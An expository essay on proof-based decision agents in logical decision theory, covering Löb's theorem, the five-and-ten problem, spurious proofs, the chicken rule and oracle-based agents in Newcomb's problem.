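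The sentence ¬A is equivalent here to "Peano Arithmetic does not prove ¬A", the kind of sentence Gödel used to show that arithmetic is incomplete. It is true, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it. An observer who trusts Peano Arithmetic still knows what the agent will say.

The slides describe programs that enumerate proofs up to a fixed size as "almost" equivalent to sentences like these. One difference is that a bounded program's action is always provable, even if the proof is too long for the program to find.

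### Nesov's utility function

The agent so far proves a separate conditional for each action. Nesov showed how to combine them into one function. He defined a utility function as a function F that meets two conditions:

- The agent proves F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent proves F(X) = Z for some particular payoff Z.

In Newcomb's problem, let F(1) be 1,000,000 and F(2) be 1,000. The first condition follows from Ax2 by checking its two halves in turn, and the second holds by definition. F then yields every action-payoff conditional "A = X ⇒ U = Z", because if A = X, then U = F(A) = F(X) = Z.

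The second condition excludes the constant function that equals U for every input. That function trivially satisfies F(A) = U, but it is useless for choosing an action because the agent doesn't know the value of U.

Nesov also proved that there can be only one utility function on the possible actions. Suppose F and G both meet the conditions but differ on some possible action X, with F(X) = Z, G(X) = Z′ and Z ≠ Z′.

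1. A = X ⇒ U = Z, from F.
2. A = X ⇒ U = Z′, from G.
3. A ≠ X, since U cannot be both.

From line 3 the agent can prove any payoff for X, including one higher than it has found for any other action. It would then take X, and the theory would prove both A = X and A ≠ X. So if the theory is consistent and the agent's limit leaves room for these extra steps, F and G agree on every possible action.

The definition would fail if it required only that the theory proves these statements. Suppose agent() returns 1, and let G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 1,000,000,000. The theory proves A = 1 by writing out the run, so it also proves G(A) = U. G would then be a second utility function, under which the agent should take both boxes. Uniqueness therefore depends on the agent not reaching such proofs.

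A single function is useful when there are many actions. An agent that has to pick a number between one and a million would otherwise need a million separate proofs. With F, it needs one proof of F(A) = U and can then look for the maximum of F by ordinary means.

F also describes how the search connects A and U. At the start, separate axioms define them, and nothing shows how one depends on the other. Once the agent has proved its conditionals, it can discard the axioms for U, because the conditionals and the axioms for A determine the payoff just as well, provided that one of the conditionals is about the action the agent actually takes. Ax2 is then a result of the search, as the commenter who wrote it had suggested, and doesn't have to be added by hand.

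### The limit and the missing proofs

This approach depends on a limit on the proof search, which somebody has to choose. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev called this limit a "magic constant" that cannot be derived from the world program alone. Raising it doesn't affect the correctness argument and only makes the search take longer. But no finite limit is high enough for every world, since one can always write a world program whose payoffs take longer to prove. Without a limit, an agent that has to examine all proofs never finishes, so it never acts. It could stop at the first proof it finds for each action, but then it might miss a later proof that would have corrected a false one. Of Slepnev's two later models, one calculates the limit from the lengths of the proofs already found, and the other gives the agent a hypothetical device for checking whether any given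 statement has a proof.

If the limit is too low, the agent may find no conditionals. When a commenter asked what the program should do in that case, Slepnev suggested a random action or zero, neither of which depends on the payoffs.

A bounded agent can also find a proof about one action but not the other. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world that pays 5 for action 1 and otherwise runs a long computation before paying 10. The computation lengthens the natural proof about action 2. If that proof exceeds the agent's limit and the proof about action 1 does not, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Its theory is consistent and the conditional it acted on is true, but it never compared 5 with 10 because it had no proof about action 2.

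Sometimes the difficulty lies in another agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the world program calls the same agent() for both players, the search quickly proves that their choices are equal, and cooperation gives the higher payoff. But Slepnev wrote that a slight difference between the players' payoffs brings the difficulty back. Each agent would now have to prove what the other does, and the other's choice again depends on there being no better proof.

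One commenter tried to make the search more tolerant of missing proofs. The agent would look for proofs of "(X ∧ A = a) ⇒ U = u", where X is any unproved assumption, and would give the payoffs less weight the longer X is. Some statement of this form can always be proved, so the agent would always have an estimate. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", a very short assumption from which the agent can prove any payoff for any action. Someone else in the thread mentioned relevant and paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, but nobody there worked out an agent that uses one.

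## How a consistent set of axioms can still recommend the wrong action

The collecting search takes one box because every absurd claim about the other action has a proof too long for the agent to find. But in some designs, a shorter argument gives a valid proof that the better action has a low payoff. Such a proof is called spurious when its conclusion holds only because the agent acts on the proof. The agent then gets the smaller payoff, even though every axiom is true and the theory is consistent. The examples rely on a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

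### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs, and let Prov(P) be the sentence expressing that P has a proof in T. The theorem is:

If T proves "Prov(P) ⇒ P", then T proves P.

To prove P, it is enough to prove that P is true if it has a proof. The philosopher Graham Priest explains in *Inference* (2021) why this is surprising. If T is sound, everything it proves is true, so "Prov(P) ⇒ P" is true for every P. Yet T proves this conditional only for those P that it also proves outright. When P is 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to the consistency of T, so a consistent T cannot prove it, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

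The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves "Prov(P) ⇒ P".

1. By Gödel's method there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "Prov(L) ⇒ P".
2. If L has a proof, so does "Prov(L) ⇒ P". "Prov(L)" has one too, because T can check the proof of L. Together they give a proof of P. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "Prov(L) ⇒ Prov(P)".
3. With the supposition, T proves "Prov(L) ⇒ P".
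4. By line 1 this is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves Prov(L), and by line 3 it proves P.

Priest points out that the same steps with "true" in place of "provable" give Curry's paradox, which proves any sentence, including "Julius Caesar was a frog". He also describes theories of arithmetic with a paraconsistent logic in which Löb's argument fails, but in these theories one cannot always infer Q from P and "P ⇒ Q".

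### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, applies the theorem to a very easy decision. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. The two programs are:

```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
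        "A = 5 ⇒ U = x, and A = 10 ⇒ U = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x > y
    if the search finds one, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The agent searches for a proof that taking 5 is better than taking 10. It takes 5 if it finds one and takes 10 otherwise. The search can succeed even though 5 is not better. To see why, let S be the sentence "A = 5 ⇒ U = 5, and A = 10 ⇒ U = 0".

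1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it, unless it has already found another proof that ranks 5 above 10. Either way it returns 5.
2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. Since A ≠ 10, the second half is vacuously true.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so the theory can prove line 4. By Löb's theorem it proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes 5.

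If the search is limited, line 1 covers only proofs within the limit, and Löb's argument must also work within that limit. According to *Embedded Agency*, the agent always takes the 5 if it searches for long enough.

The theory contains no false statements. S is true of this agent because the agent takes 5. Searching longer doesn't help, since the agent still finds a proof that ranks 5 above 10.

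The chapter also appeared as a forum post, Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018). A comment there reproduces an exchange from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, in which a reader asked what was so hard to formalise, given that any human would take the $10. Demski answered that someone who knows they will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about taking the $5, for example that they would have to be blind to do it. These ideas do no harm, because the person takes the $10 anyway. The agent's absurd idea is instead about the $10, so it never takes the $10 and never finds out that the idea is wrong.

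### Which searches fail

In this code a proof can only lead to 5, and 10 is the default. If the two roles were swapped, the same argument would make the agent prove "A = 10 ⇒ U = 10, and A = 5 ⇒ U = 0" and take 10, which is the right action but for an equally bad reason.

One could remove the asymmetry by letting the agent look for a proof of any ranking and act on the first it finds. Line 1 then no longer holds, because even if S has a proof, the agent may find a proof of the honest ranking first. If it searches proofs from shortest to longest, it takes the 10, since the honest proof is very short here. *Embedded Agency* warns that this is not reliable, because in a world that pays the same amounts but is harder to predict, the honest proof is longer, while a spurious proof can skip the complicated part. A discussion of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise predicts that the honest proof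 will come first in simple cases, and that a spurious one becomes more likely to do so as the world gets more complicated. Both predictions about proof lengths are plausible but unproven.

The collecting search continues after it finds a ranking of the actions. Suppose it finds S and stores 5 for action 5 and 0 for action 10. If a proof of "A = 10 ⇒ U = 10" lies within the limit, the search finds that too and also stores 10 for action 10, so the agent takes 10. A proof of S therefore doesn't make this agent take 5, and the premise needed to apply Löb's theorem to S is missing.

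### A proof searcher that misleads the agent

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs might be a problem for Slepnev's kind of agent, and Nesov and a commenter called orthonormal asked for a formal version. Slepnev supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent leaves the proof search to another program and only checks the proof it receives. If the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action.

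His first version handed the agent a fixed proof P. That cannot work, because P would have to contain statements about what the agent does when given P, and a text is never long enough to contain itself along with something else. So he introduced a program Q that generates the proof. With his actions renamed to match the five-and-ten problem, the programs are:

```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 5: return 5
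    else: return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, that
        "agent(Q()) == a ⇒ world() == u,
         and agent(Q()) ≠ a ⇒ world() ≤ u":
        return a
    else: do whatever
```

Write A for the value of agent(Q()), and let X be the sentence "A = 5 ⇒ U = 5, and A ≠ 5 ⇒ U ≤ 5". Q goes through all proofs until it finds one of X, then returns it. (X mentions Q and Q mentions X. Programmers can arrange this by quining, the technique for writing a program that contains its own text.)

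1. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q returns one.
2. The agent checks it, finds no error, and returns 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its premise is false.
4. So if X has a proof, X is true. The theory can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.
5. Q therefore does return a proof of X, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

One commenter asked whether such a proof system must be unsound, then withdrew the comment after noticing that "A ≠ 5 ⇒ U ≤ 5" becomes true once the agent takes 5.

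According to Nesov, the failure occurs because Q rejects honest proofs and returns only the spurious one, which he called "motivated skepticism", and the agent acts on whatever valid proof it gets. An ordinary search accepts any proof, so a proof of X would not guarantee that the agent takes 5. Slepnev concluded that an agent cannot rely on just any proof searcher, even one that returns only valid proofs.

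Q can arise without anyone building it on purpose. Slepnev's example combines the world mentioned earlier, which runs a long computation before yielding 10, with a searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs. The spurious proof can ignore the long branch, so the searcher may find that proof first. If the long branch yields 0 instead, the agent may take the right action, but still because of a spurious proof.

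Could a cleverly written world also fool an agent that lists proofs by length and acts on the first one that shows an action to be best? Orthonormal asked this, and Slepnev didn't know. A commenter called gRR proposed several such worlds, and the reasons they failed are instructive:

- In the early versions, "if S has a proof, then S" did not follow from the code, because the agent might find a different proof first. (S here is the spurious ranking that gRR wanted the agent to find.)
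- gRR tried to exclude other proofs by assuming that the proof system is sound. Slepnev replied that the agent can't assume this, because soundness implies consistency.
- In another version, a proof of S did make S true, but for every possible agent. The supposedly better action then really paid 0, and an agent that avoided it made no mistake. gRR withdrew this version.
- The last attempt gave the world a stronger theory than the agent, Peano Arithmetic plus the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Slepnev questioned one of the steps, and gRR did not reply.

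The thread showed that a biased searcher can mislead an agent, but not that a world can mislead an unbiased one.

### Agents that know the order of their own search

The difficulty in gRR's attempts was getting from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it first". Benson-Tilsen studied a class of agents for which this step is valid. They have a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports correctly whether Peano Arithmetic proves a given sentence. Each agent works as follows:

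1. For each action a, go through a fixed list of the possible payoffs and ask of each payoff u whether Peano Arithmetic proves "A = a ⇒ U = u".
2. At the first yes, store the pair (a, u) and move on to the next action.
3. Take the action with the highest stored payoff. In a tie, take the action with the higher number.

The payoff depends only on the action, and Peano Arithmetic proves each action's true payoff. Like Slepnev's agent, this agent collects a payoff for every action before it decides, but it keeps only one payoff per action.

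For a given action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. It will certainly get a yes for the true payoff. If it gets a yes for a different payoff earlier, Peano Arithmetic proves two different payoffs for that action and so proves that the agent doesn't take it. Every conditional about the action is then provable, including the one for the first payoff on the list, so the agent stores that payoff.

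Now let the list for action 5 begin with 5 and the list for action 10 begin with 0.

1. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves A ≠ 10. Then it proves "A = 10 ⇒ U = 0". That is the first sentence the agent asks about for action 10, so it stores 0.
2. For action 5 it stores 5, which is both the true payoff and the first on the list.
3. The agent takes 5, so A ≠ 10.
4. Peano Arithmetic can prove lines 1 to 3. By Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes 5.

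For two actions with different payoffs, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that, ties aside, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff listed for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first payoff listed for the worse action. The worse action then "dominates" the better one.

With more actions, an action is safe if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. Exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it. The proof again uses Löb's theorem. If the agent took an unsafe action a, Peano Arithmetic could prove that a proof of A ≠ a would lead the agent to avoid a. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic would then prove A ≠ a. This is impossible because A ≠ a would be false and Peano Arithmetic is sound.

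A corollary is that the agent gets the highest available payoff in every such world only if the list for each action begins with the highest possible payoff. (If there is no highest one, a symbol that counts as larger than every number will do.) With such lists, a proof of A ≠ a would make the agent store the maximum for a, so it would take some action for which it had stored the maximum. A sound theory never refutes the action that the agent really takes, so the maximum would be that action's true payoff. Therefore, if no action yields the maximum, the theory contains no such proof, and the agent compares the true payoffs. This resembles the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that the theory proves it will not take.

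The earlier procedure for choosing among High, Med and Low also started from the highest payoff, but it recommended Med. The agent it analysed had a program that returned Low regardless, so the agent could not refute a false-sounding conditional by acting on it. Starting from the highest payoff works for Benson-Tilsen's agents because they act on what they find.

The corollary applies only to agents that keep the first payoff they find for each action. Slepnev's search keeps all of them.

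### Judging a conditional by the length of its proof

In Slepnev's bounded search, genuine conditionals had short proofs and spurious ones had long proofs. During a workshop on decision theory held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate the two in general: if the shortest proof of "P ⇒ Q" is much shorter than that of "P ⇒ not Q", then Q is what would really follow if P were true. He left "much shorter" and "really follow" informal.

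*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with a world where action 2 yields a utility of 5, and action 1 yields 10 if Peano Arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 10", where A is the agent's action and U is the utility, and otherwise takes action 2.

If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, action 1 would give U = 10. But PA proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0". To see why, let T be PA with the added axiom "A = 1 and U ≠ 0".

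1. In T, the payoff for action 1 is not 0, so PA is consistent.
2. Since the agent takes action 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and see that the agent takes action 1. So PA proves A = 1, and with line 2 it proves U = 10.
4. PA is consistent (line 1) and proves T's extra axiom (line 3), so T is consistent.
5. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.
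6. PA therefore refutes the added axiom, which means that it proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0".

PA does not prove "A = 1 ⇒ U = 10", because by Gödel's theorem it has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In those models, the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, and the payoff is 0. So the agent in fact takes action 2 and gets 5. The criterion picks the wrong action because there is a proof of the conditional with the wrong payoff but not of the one with the right payoff.

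The example also works when both conditionals have proofs. If the agent searches only proofs of length up to n, the wrong conditional has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof of the right conditional must be longer than n, or the agent would find it and take action 1. One such proof consists of running the agent and checking that it doesn't take action 1, so the right conditional is also proved vacuously.

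The argument for "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" fails as practical reasoning at line 2. The inference goes from the agent's action to the conclusion that the search must have succeeded, and from there to conclusions about PA. This is valid logic, but it goes from an effect to its cause. Someone who asks what utility action 1 would yield wants to hold the consistency of PA fixed.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revises the proof-length criterion by adding both "PA is consistent" and "A = 1" as premises, although together they contradict the facts, and comparing how quickly each payoff follows. The payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the world's code, while the payoff of 0 requires a longer proof using Gödel's theorem, so the revised criterion gets this case right. According to an update to the post, another counterexample has since refuted the revised criterion too.

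### "Provable" and "found by the agent"

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the step from "S has a proof" to "the agent takes 5", because an agent acts only on a proof it finds. If the agent stops at the first ranking it proves, whichever action that ranking favors, the theory has to prove that no ranking contrary to S comes earlier in the search, and the obvious way to prove this is to assume consistency. If the agent searches for S alone, the step is valid, but the agent was then built either to take 5 or to run forever, and the paper questions why its never taking 10 should be a concern.

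Someone replied in the same thread that the five-and-ten problem is not specific to any one algorithm. An agent that considers taking 5 has to assume something about the reasoning that would lead it to do so, and the problem tests what a given design assumes. They added that failure is not inevitable, and that one usually has to alter an algorithm before the test applies. The poster fairly answered that this did not defend the use of Löb's theorem.

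The step does hold for some agent designs, though. The agent in *Embedded Agency* fits neither of the two descriptions. It accepts any proof that ranks 5 above 10, and it takes 10 if it finds none. No earlier proof can interfere, because every proof it looks for would make it take 5. For Benson-Tilsen's agents, the oracle and the known order of the list make the step valid. The objection still applies to an agent that acts on whichever ranking it proves first, and Slepnev had raised it against gRR. In the informal derivation, Benson-Tilsen marks the same steps as doubtful, because if they were always valid, the agent could prove that it takes 10 the same way it proves that it takes 5.

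*Pitfalls with proofs* describes a robot that takes an action whenever it has a proof that it will, and uses Löb's theorem to conclude that the robot could be led to take the $5. One reader raised a related objection, that a theory which proves "Prov(P) ⇒ P" for every P is inconsistent. That is true, but the argument needs this conditional for only one sentence, and gets it from the robot's behavior. The post is wrong to conclude that such a proof exists for every action, since a consistent theory can't prove both that the robot takes the $5 and that it takes the $10. Which proof exists depends on how the robot searches for proofs or who supplies them, as it did with Q.

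The wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, partly agrees with the objection. It says that whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it may deduce about itself. In one version of the problem in the entry, an agent concludes that it will not take $5, derives from that an arbitrarily high payoff for taking $5, and takes it. The collecting search cannot complete this reasoning. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* instead blames the use of the logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. That diagnosis seems right, but the counterfactual "if" still needs a definition.

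### A little uncertainty about the action

If the agent were never certain of its own action, it would never refute a premise of the form "A = a". *Embedded Agency* doubts that this helps much. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run into the usual spurious proof when it reasons about that case.

When a commenter on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* suggested giving the agent a small random chance of changing its action, Slepnev asked how this would work in Newcomb's problem, where the world runs the agent twice. If both runs share one random source, the description of the world already specifies where the agent's copies are. If each run has its own source, a random change in one gives the agent no information about the other, and the agent still has to work out logically how the two runs are connected.

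Gurkenglas, a commenter on Demski and Garrabrant's post, made a more careful proposal. The agent chooses a probability p of taking 10, but must give each action at least an infinitesimal probability ε. It looks for a proof that its expected payoff is a particular linear function of p, then maximises that function. If it proves that taking 10 pays 0, it takes 5 with probability 1 − ε and expects 5 − 5ε, but its expected payoff is actually 5 + 5ε. The spurious claim is therefore false even when the agent acts on it, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

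Garrabrant replied with an example in which the spurious proof is about something outside the agent. The agent has a twin with the same source code and the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Since the twins always do the same thing, the expected payoff is 5 + 5p. But if Löb's theorem also yields a proof that the twin takes 5, the expected payoff is 5 − 5p. The agent then has two payoff functions and needs a fallback, which Garrabrant assumed is to take 5. This makes the proof about the twin succeed. In the last reply of the exchange, Gurkenglas answered that the twin randomises too, so the agent can prove neither that the twin takes 5 nor that the two always match.

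### How to spot a spurious proof

Checking the axioms for consistency won't reveal the fault, because they have a model. Checking the proof won't either, because it is valid. One can instead change the problem and see whether the decision changes with it. The simplest change is to swap the payoffs while leaving the agent alone, so that action 5 pays 10 and action 10 pays 5. Another is to change the order in which the agent searches, or which action it treats as the default. The table gives the action that each agent takes, with 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs:

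| Agent | Original payoffs | Swapped payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 if it proves 5 better, otherwise 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes 10 if it proves 10 better, otherwise 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Benson-Tilsen's agent, payoffs listed from 0 upwards | 10 | 10 |
| Benson-Tilsen's agent, payoffs listed from 10 downwards | 10 | 5 |
| Collecting search with a high enough limit | 10 | 5 |

The first three agents ignore the payoffs, but two of them solve the original problem correctly, so testing only that case would miss the fault. The third is the easiest to write by accident, since counting upwards from 0 is a natural way to go through a list. Its choice comes from the rule for ties. If Peano Arithmetic proves A ≠ 5, the agent stores 0 for action 5 and a value at least as high for action 10, so it takes 10. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic does prove A ≠ 5, so the agent takes 10 whichever action has the higher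 payoff.

Another useful test is to lengthen the computation in one branch of the world without changing its payoff. The decision should stay the same, but an agent that acts on the first ranking it finds may change it. An agent that uses a collecting search may also change it, if the correct proof no longer fits within the limit. The two failures can be told apart by looking at the conditional about the rejected action. In the collecting search, that conditional may be missing. If there is one, it can be checked by replacing agent() with a program that always takes the rejected action and running the world. With "return 10" in place of the agent, the five-and-ten world pays 10, whereas S gives 0.

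## Making the agent's action unprovable

In the five-and-ten examples, the agent goes wrong when the theory can refute "A = 10", because the theory can then prove any payoff for that action. If the theory never proved "A ≠ a" for an available action a, it could prove at most one payoff for each action. In 2011 Nesov and Slepnev found a way to prevent such proofs by having the agent take action a if it finds a proof of "A ≠ a".

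Nesov worked out the rule in April of that year, as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev published an agent that uses it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. With T for the agent's theory, the agent works like this:

1. For each available action a, ask whether T proves "A ≠ a". If it does, take a at once.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that T proves "A = a ⇒ U = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
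3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe, after the contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If T proved that the agent doesn't take action 2, the agent would take action 2 and the theorem would be false. A sound theory has no false theorems, so T doesn't prove this and step 1 never triggers.

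A commenter proposed a gentler procedure, in which the agent would skip step 1 and choose the best action among those that T does not refute. Nesov objected that if T proved "A = 1", the agent would take action 1 whatever the payoffs, because no other action would be left. He called this fatalist decision-making, in which the agent asks "What do the laws of nature say I'm going to do?"

### Why the agent needs an oracle

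An ordinary program cannot carry out step 1, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. If we limit the search to proofs of length N, as in the bounded search, the program halts, but T can again refute every action the agent does not take.

Under the limited rule, if T is consistent, every proof of "A ≠ a" is longer than the limit N, which somebody still has to choose. If a proof fitted within the limit, the agent would take an action that T proves it does not take. Writing out the agent's run would then give a proof in T that it does take that action, so T would be inconsistent.

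A halting oracle removes the limit. It reports whether any given program ever halts, which no ordinary program can do in general. To learn whether T proves a sentence, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches through all proofs in T and halts when it finds one of that sentence. The program halts exactly when T proves the sentence.

One reader doubted that an oracle could answer questions about programs that call the oracle themselves. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only about proof searches, which are ordinary programs that don't call the oracle. The sentences these searches try to prove mention the agent and its oracle, so T needs some axioms about the oracle. He thought an axiom that identical questions get identical answers would be enough for the Newcomb proof.

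The oracle also stops T from proving the agent's action by writing out the run, because the run now includes the oracle's answers. T can prove that a "yes" is correct by checking the proof in question, but it cannot do the same for a "no". An inconsistent theory proves everything, so "T does not prove A ≠ 2" implies that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T cannot prove that. The agent gets past step 1 only if the oracle answers "no" for every action, so T cannot prove that the agent gets past step 1, even though the agent is still deterministic.

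### Newcomb's problem in two lemmas

Let T be a sound theory such as Peano Arithmetic, with true axioms about the oracle. Slepnev's proof that the agent takes one box has two parts.

**Lemma 1.** T proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000". Both proofs use the code of world() but not the code of agent().

**Lemma 2.** T proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it proved "A = 1 ⇒ U = 42". Then:

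1. By Lemma 1, T also proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000". U cannot be both, so T proves A ≠ 1.
2. Step 1 of the agent's program therefore triggers. The agent takes action 1, or action 2 if it checks that first and T refutes that too.
3. Either way, the agent takes an action that T proves it does not take. So T has a false theorem, which contradicts its soundness.

The same argument works for action 2. Since T refutes neither action, the agent reaches step 2, finds exactly the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, and takes one box.

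Here the absurd claims about taking both boxes are not theorems, whereas in the bounded search they were theorems that the agent could not reach in time. Slepnev can therefore define the best action relative to T. If T proves a payoff for each action, the best action is the one with the highest proved payoff, and the agent takes it. The world program does not need to mark where the agent's copies are. If someone scrambles the code of world() and T can prove the scrambled version equivalent to the original, the agent still takes one box. The proof also works for a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents.

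T cannot prove Lemma 2, because that would require it to prove its own consistency. The proof takes place in a stronger theory, such as the set theory ZFC, while the agent checks only what T proves. One commenter objected that a theory that proves "A = 1" also proves "A ≠ 2", so step 1 should make the agent take both boxes. That would follow if the proof took place in T.

### Where the proof needs soundness

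Slepnev's post at first said that a refuted action would make T inconsistent. He changed "inconsistent" to "unsound" after a reader called Misha objected. The correction matters because this agent can fail even with a consistent theory.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent doesn't take the action it checks first. Say that is action 1. If T proves A ≠ 1, then T also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that step 1 makes the agent take action 1. T then proves both A ≠ 1 and A = 1, so it is inconsistent.

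For action 2, T would also have to know that the agent got past its check of action 1, and T cannot prove this. Let T be Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but by Gödel's theorem adding it creates no contradiction. Then:

1. T contains Peano Arithmetic, so T proves that T is inconsistent.
2. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves that T proves A ≠ 1.
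3. From this T concludes that the agent takes action 1 at its first check. So T proves A = 1 and A ≠ 2.
4. T is in fact consistent, so it does not also prove A ≠ 1. The oracle answers "no" for action 1.
5. The oracle answers "yes" for action 2, and the agent takes both boxes.

This doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the agent would take action 2 in any world. A derivation in the comments shows that with two actions, the proof works as long as T does not prove its own inconsistency, which is a weaker assumption than full soundness.

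### Models in which the agent acts differently

T does not prove A ≠ 2, so it has a model in which A = 2, and likewise a model for each of the other actions. In the standard model, which consists of the ordinary whole numbers, the agent takes one box, as it really does. So any model in which it takes both boxes must be non-standard, meaning that it contains all the ordinary numbers and, above them, further objects that also obey the axioms of arithmetic.

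These objects explain how the agent can take both boxes in the model. One of them can satisfy the formula "x codes a proof of A ≠ 2". It is not a real proof, because it corresponds to no finite series of steps, but it counts as one inside the model, so step 1 triggers and the agent takes action 2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take both boxes only if step 1 triggers, because T can prove that it otherwise takes one box.

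T proves the agent's conditional "A = a ⇒ U = u" exactly when U = u in every model of T in which A = a. The chicken rule guarantees that at least one such model exists, so the conditional is not vacuously true, even though the action never occurs in the standard model.

Nesov at first thought that this solved an old problem, since it yields a consistent theory of what follows from each action. He then found it less interesting than he had hoped, because one could get a similar result by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that T cannot analyse. But that replacement requires first finding every copy of the agent in the world program, which is much of the problem. The chicken rule needs no such replacement because it is part of the agent's code, so every copy contains it.

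### Trying the best payoff first

Slepnev later restated the agent in provability logic, where □ before a sentence means that Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves it. The logic is decidable, meaning a program can determine whether any formula is a theorem. If an agent and a world have finitely many actions and payoffs and can be written as such formulas, a real computer can calculate what the agent does.

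*Third-person counterfactuals* gives a version of this agent that considers payoffs from best to worst:

```
for each payoff u, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A = a ⇒ U = u": return a
return a default action
```

In Newcomb's problem, the agent first checks whether PA proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000". PA proves this, so the agent takes one box and stops.

This program has no chicken rule, but the order of the payoffs has the same effect. As with Benson-Tilsen's lists that begin with the highest payoff, if PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that taking that action yields the best payoff. The agent would then stop during its first pass through the actions. If PA is sound, the agent can stop there only at an action that really yields the best payoff. So spurious conditionals can exist only when the agent gets the best payoff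 anyway.

PA can prove this agent's action. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision depends on a single "yes", which PA can confirm. PA therefore proves A = 1, and so also proves every absurd claim about what would happen if the agent took both boxes. The agent never asks about those claims because it has already stopped.

*Third-person counterfactuals* also uses the idea to judge an agent from outside. It defines an action a as leading to a payoff u if PA proves "A = a ⇒ U = u" and does not prove "A ≠ a". If PA proves "A ≠ a", or proves no payoff for a, the definition gives no answer. For example, if an agent's program returns action 3 regardless of the world, the payoffs of actions 1 and 2 are undefined. This is reasonable, since nothing indicates which parts of the world should change along with the agent's output.

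When every action leads to some payoff in this sense, the agent above takes the best action. It cannot stop at a higher payoff, because PA does not prove that any action leads to one, and it stops when it reaches the best action's payoff.

Forum participants later claimed that the results also hold without an oracle, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. This is plausible for worlds whose payoffs have short proofs, and it would give programs that could run in principle, but it brings back the limit on proof length that the oracle was introduced to remove.

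### A world in which the agent takes the worse action

The non-standard models can also mislead the agent. Consider a world with two actions and three possible payoffs:

- Action 2 pays 5.
- Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. In that case it pays 0.

Action 1 is better. If an agent takes it, PA does not prove that the agent doesn't, because PA is sound, and so the agent gets 10. This is true of every agent, including a program that just returns 1, so the payoff depends only on the action taken, as Slepnev's condition for a fair test requires.

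The agent that tries the best payoff first takes action 2. To see why, let C be the sentence "if A = 1, then PA proves A ≠ 1", and reason inside PA:

1. Suppose C has a proof. When A = 1 and PA proves A ≠ 1, the world pays 0. So "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0" has a proof too.
2. Now suppose A = 1. PA proves "A = 2 ⇒ U = 5" from the code of the world, so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have taken action 1 only because it found a proof of "A = 1 ⇒ U = 10" or of "A = 1 ⇒ U = 5".
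3. Either one conflicts with the conditional in line 1, so PA proves A ≠ 1.
4. Lines 2 and 3 derive the conclusion of C from its premise. So if C has a proof, C is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, and therefore "A = 1 ⇒ U = 0".

If the agent took action 1, C would imply that PA proves A ≠ 1, which would be a false theorem. So the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

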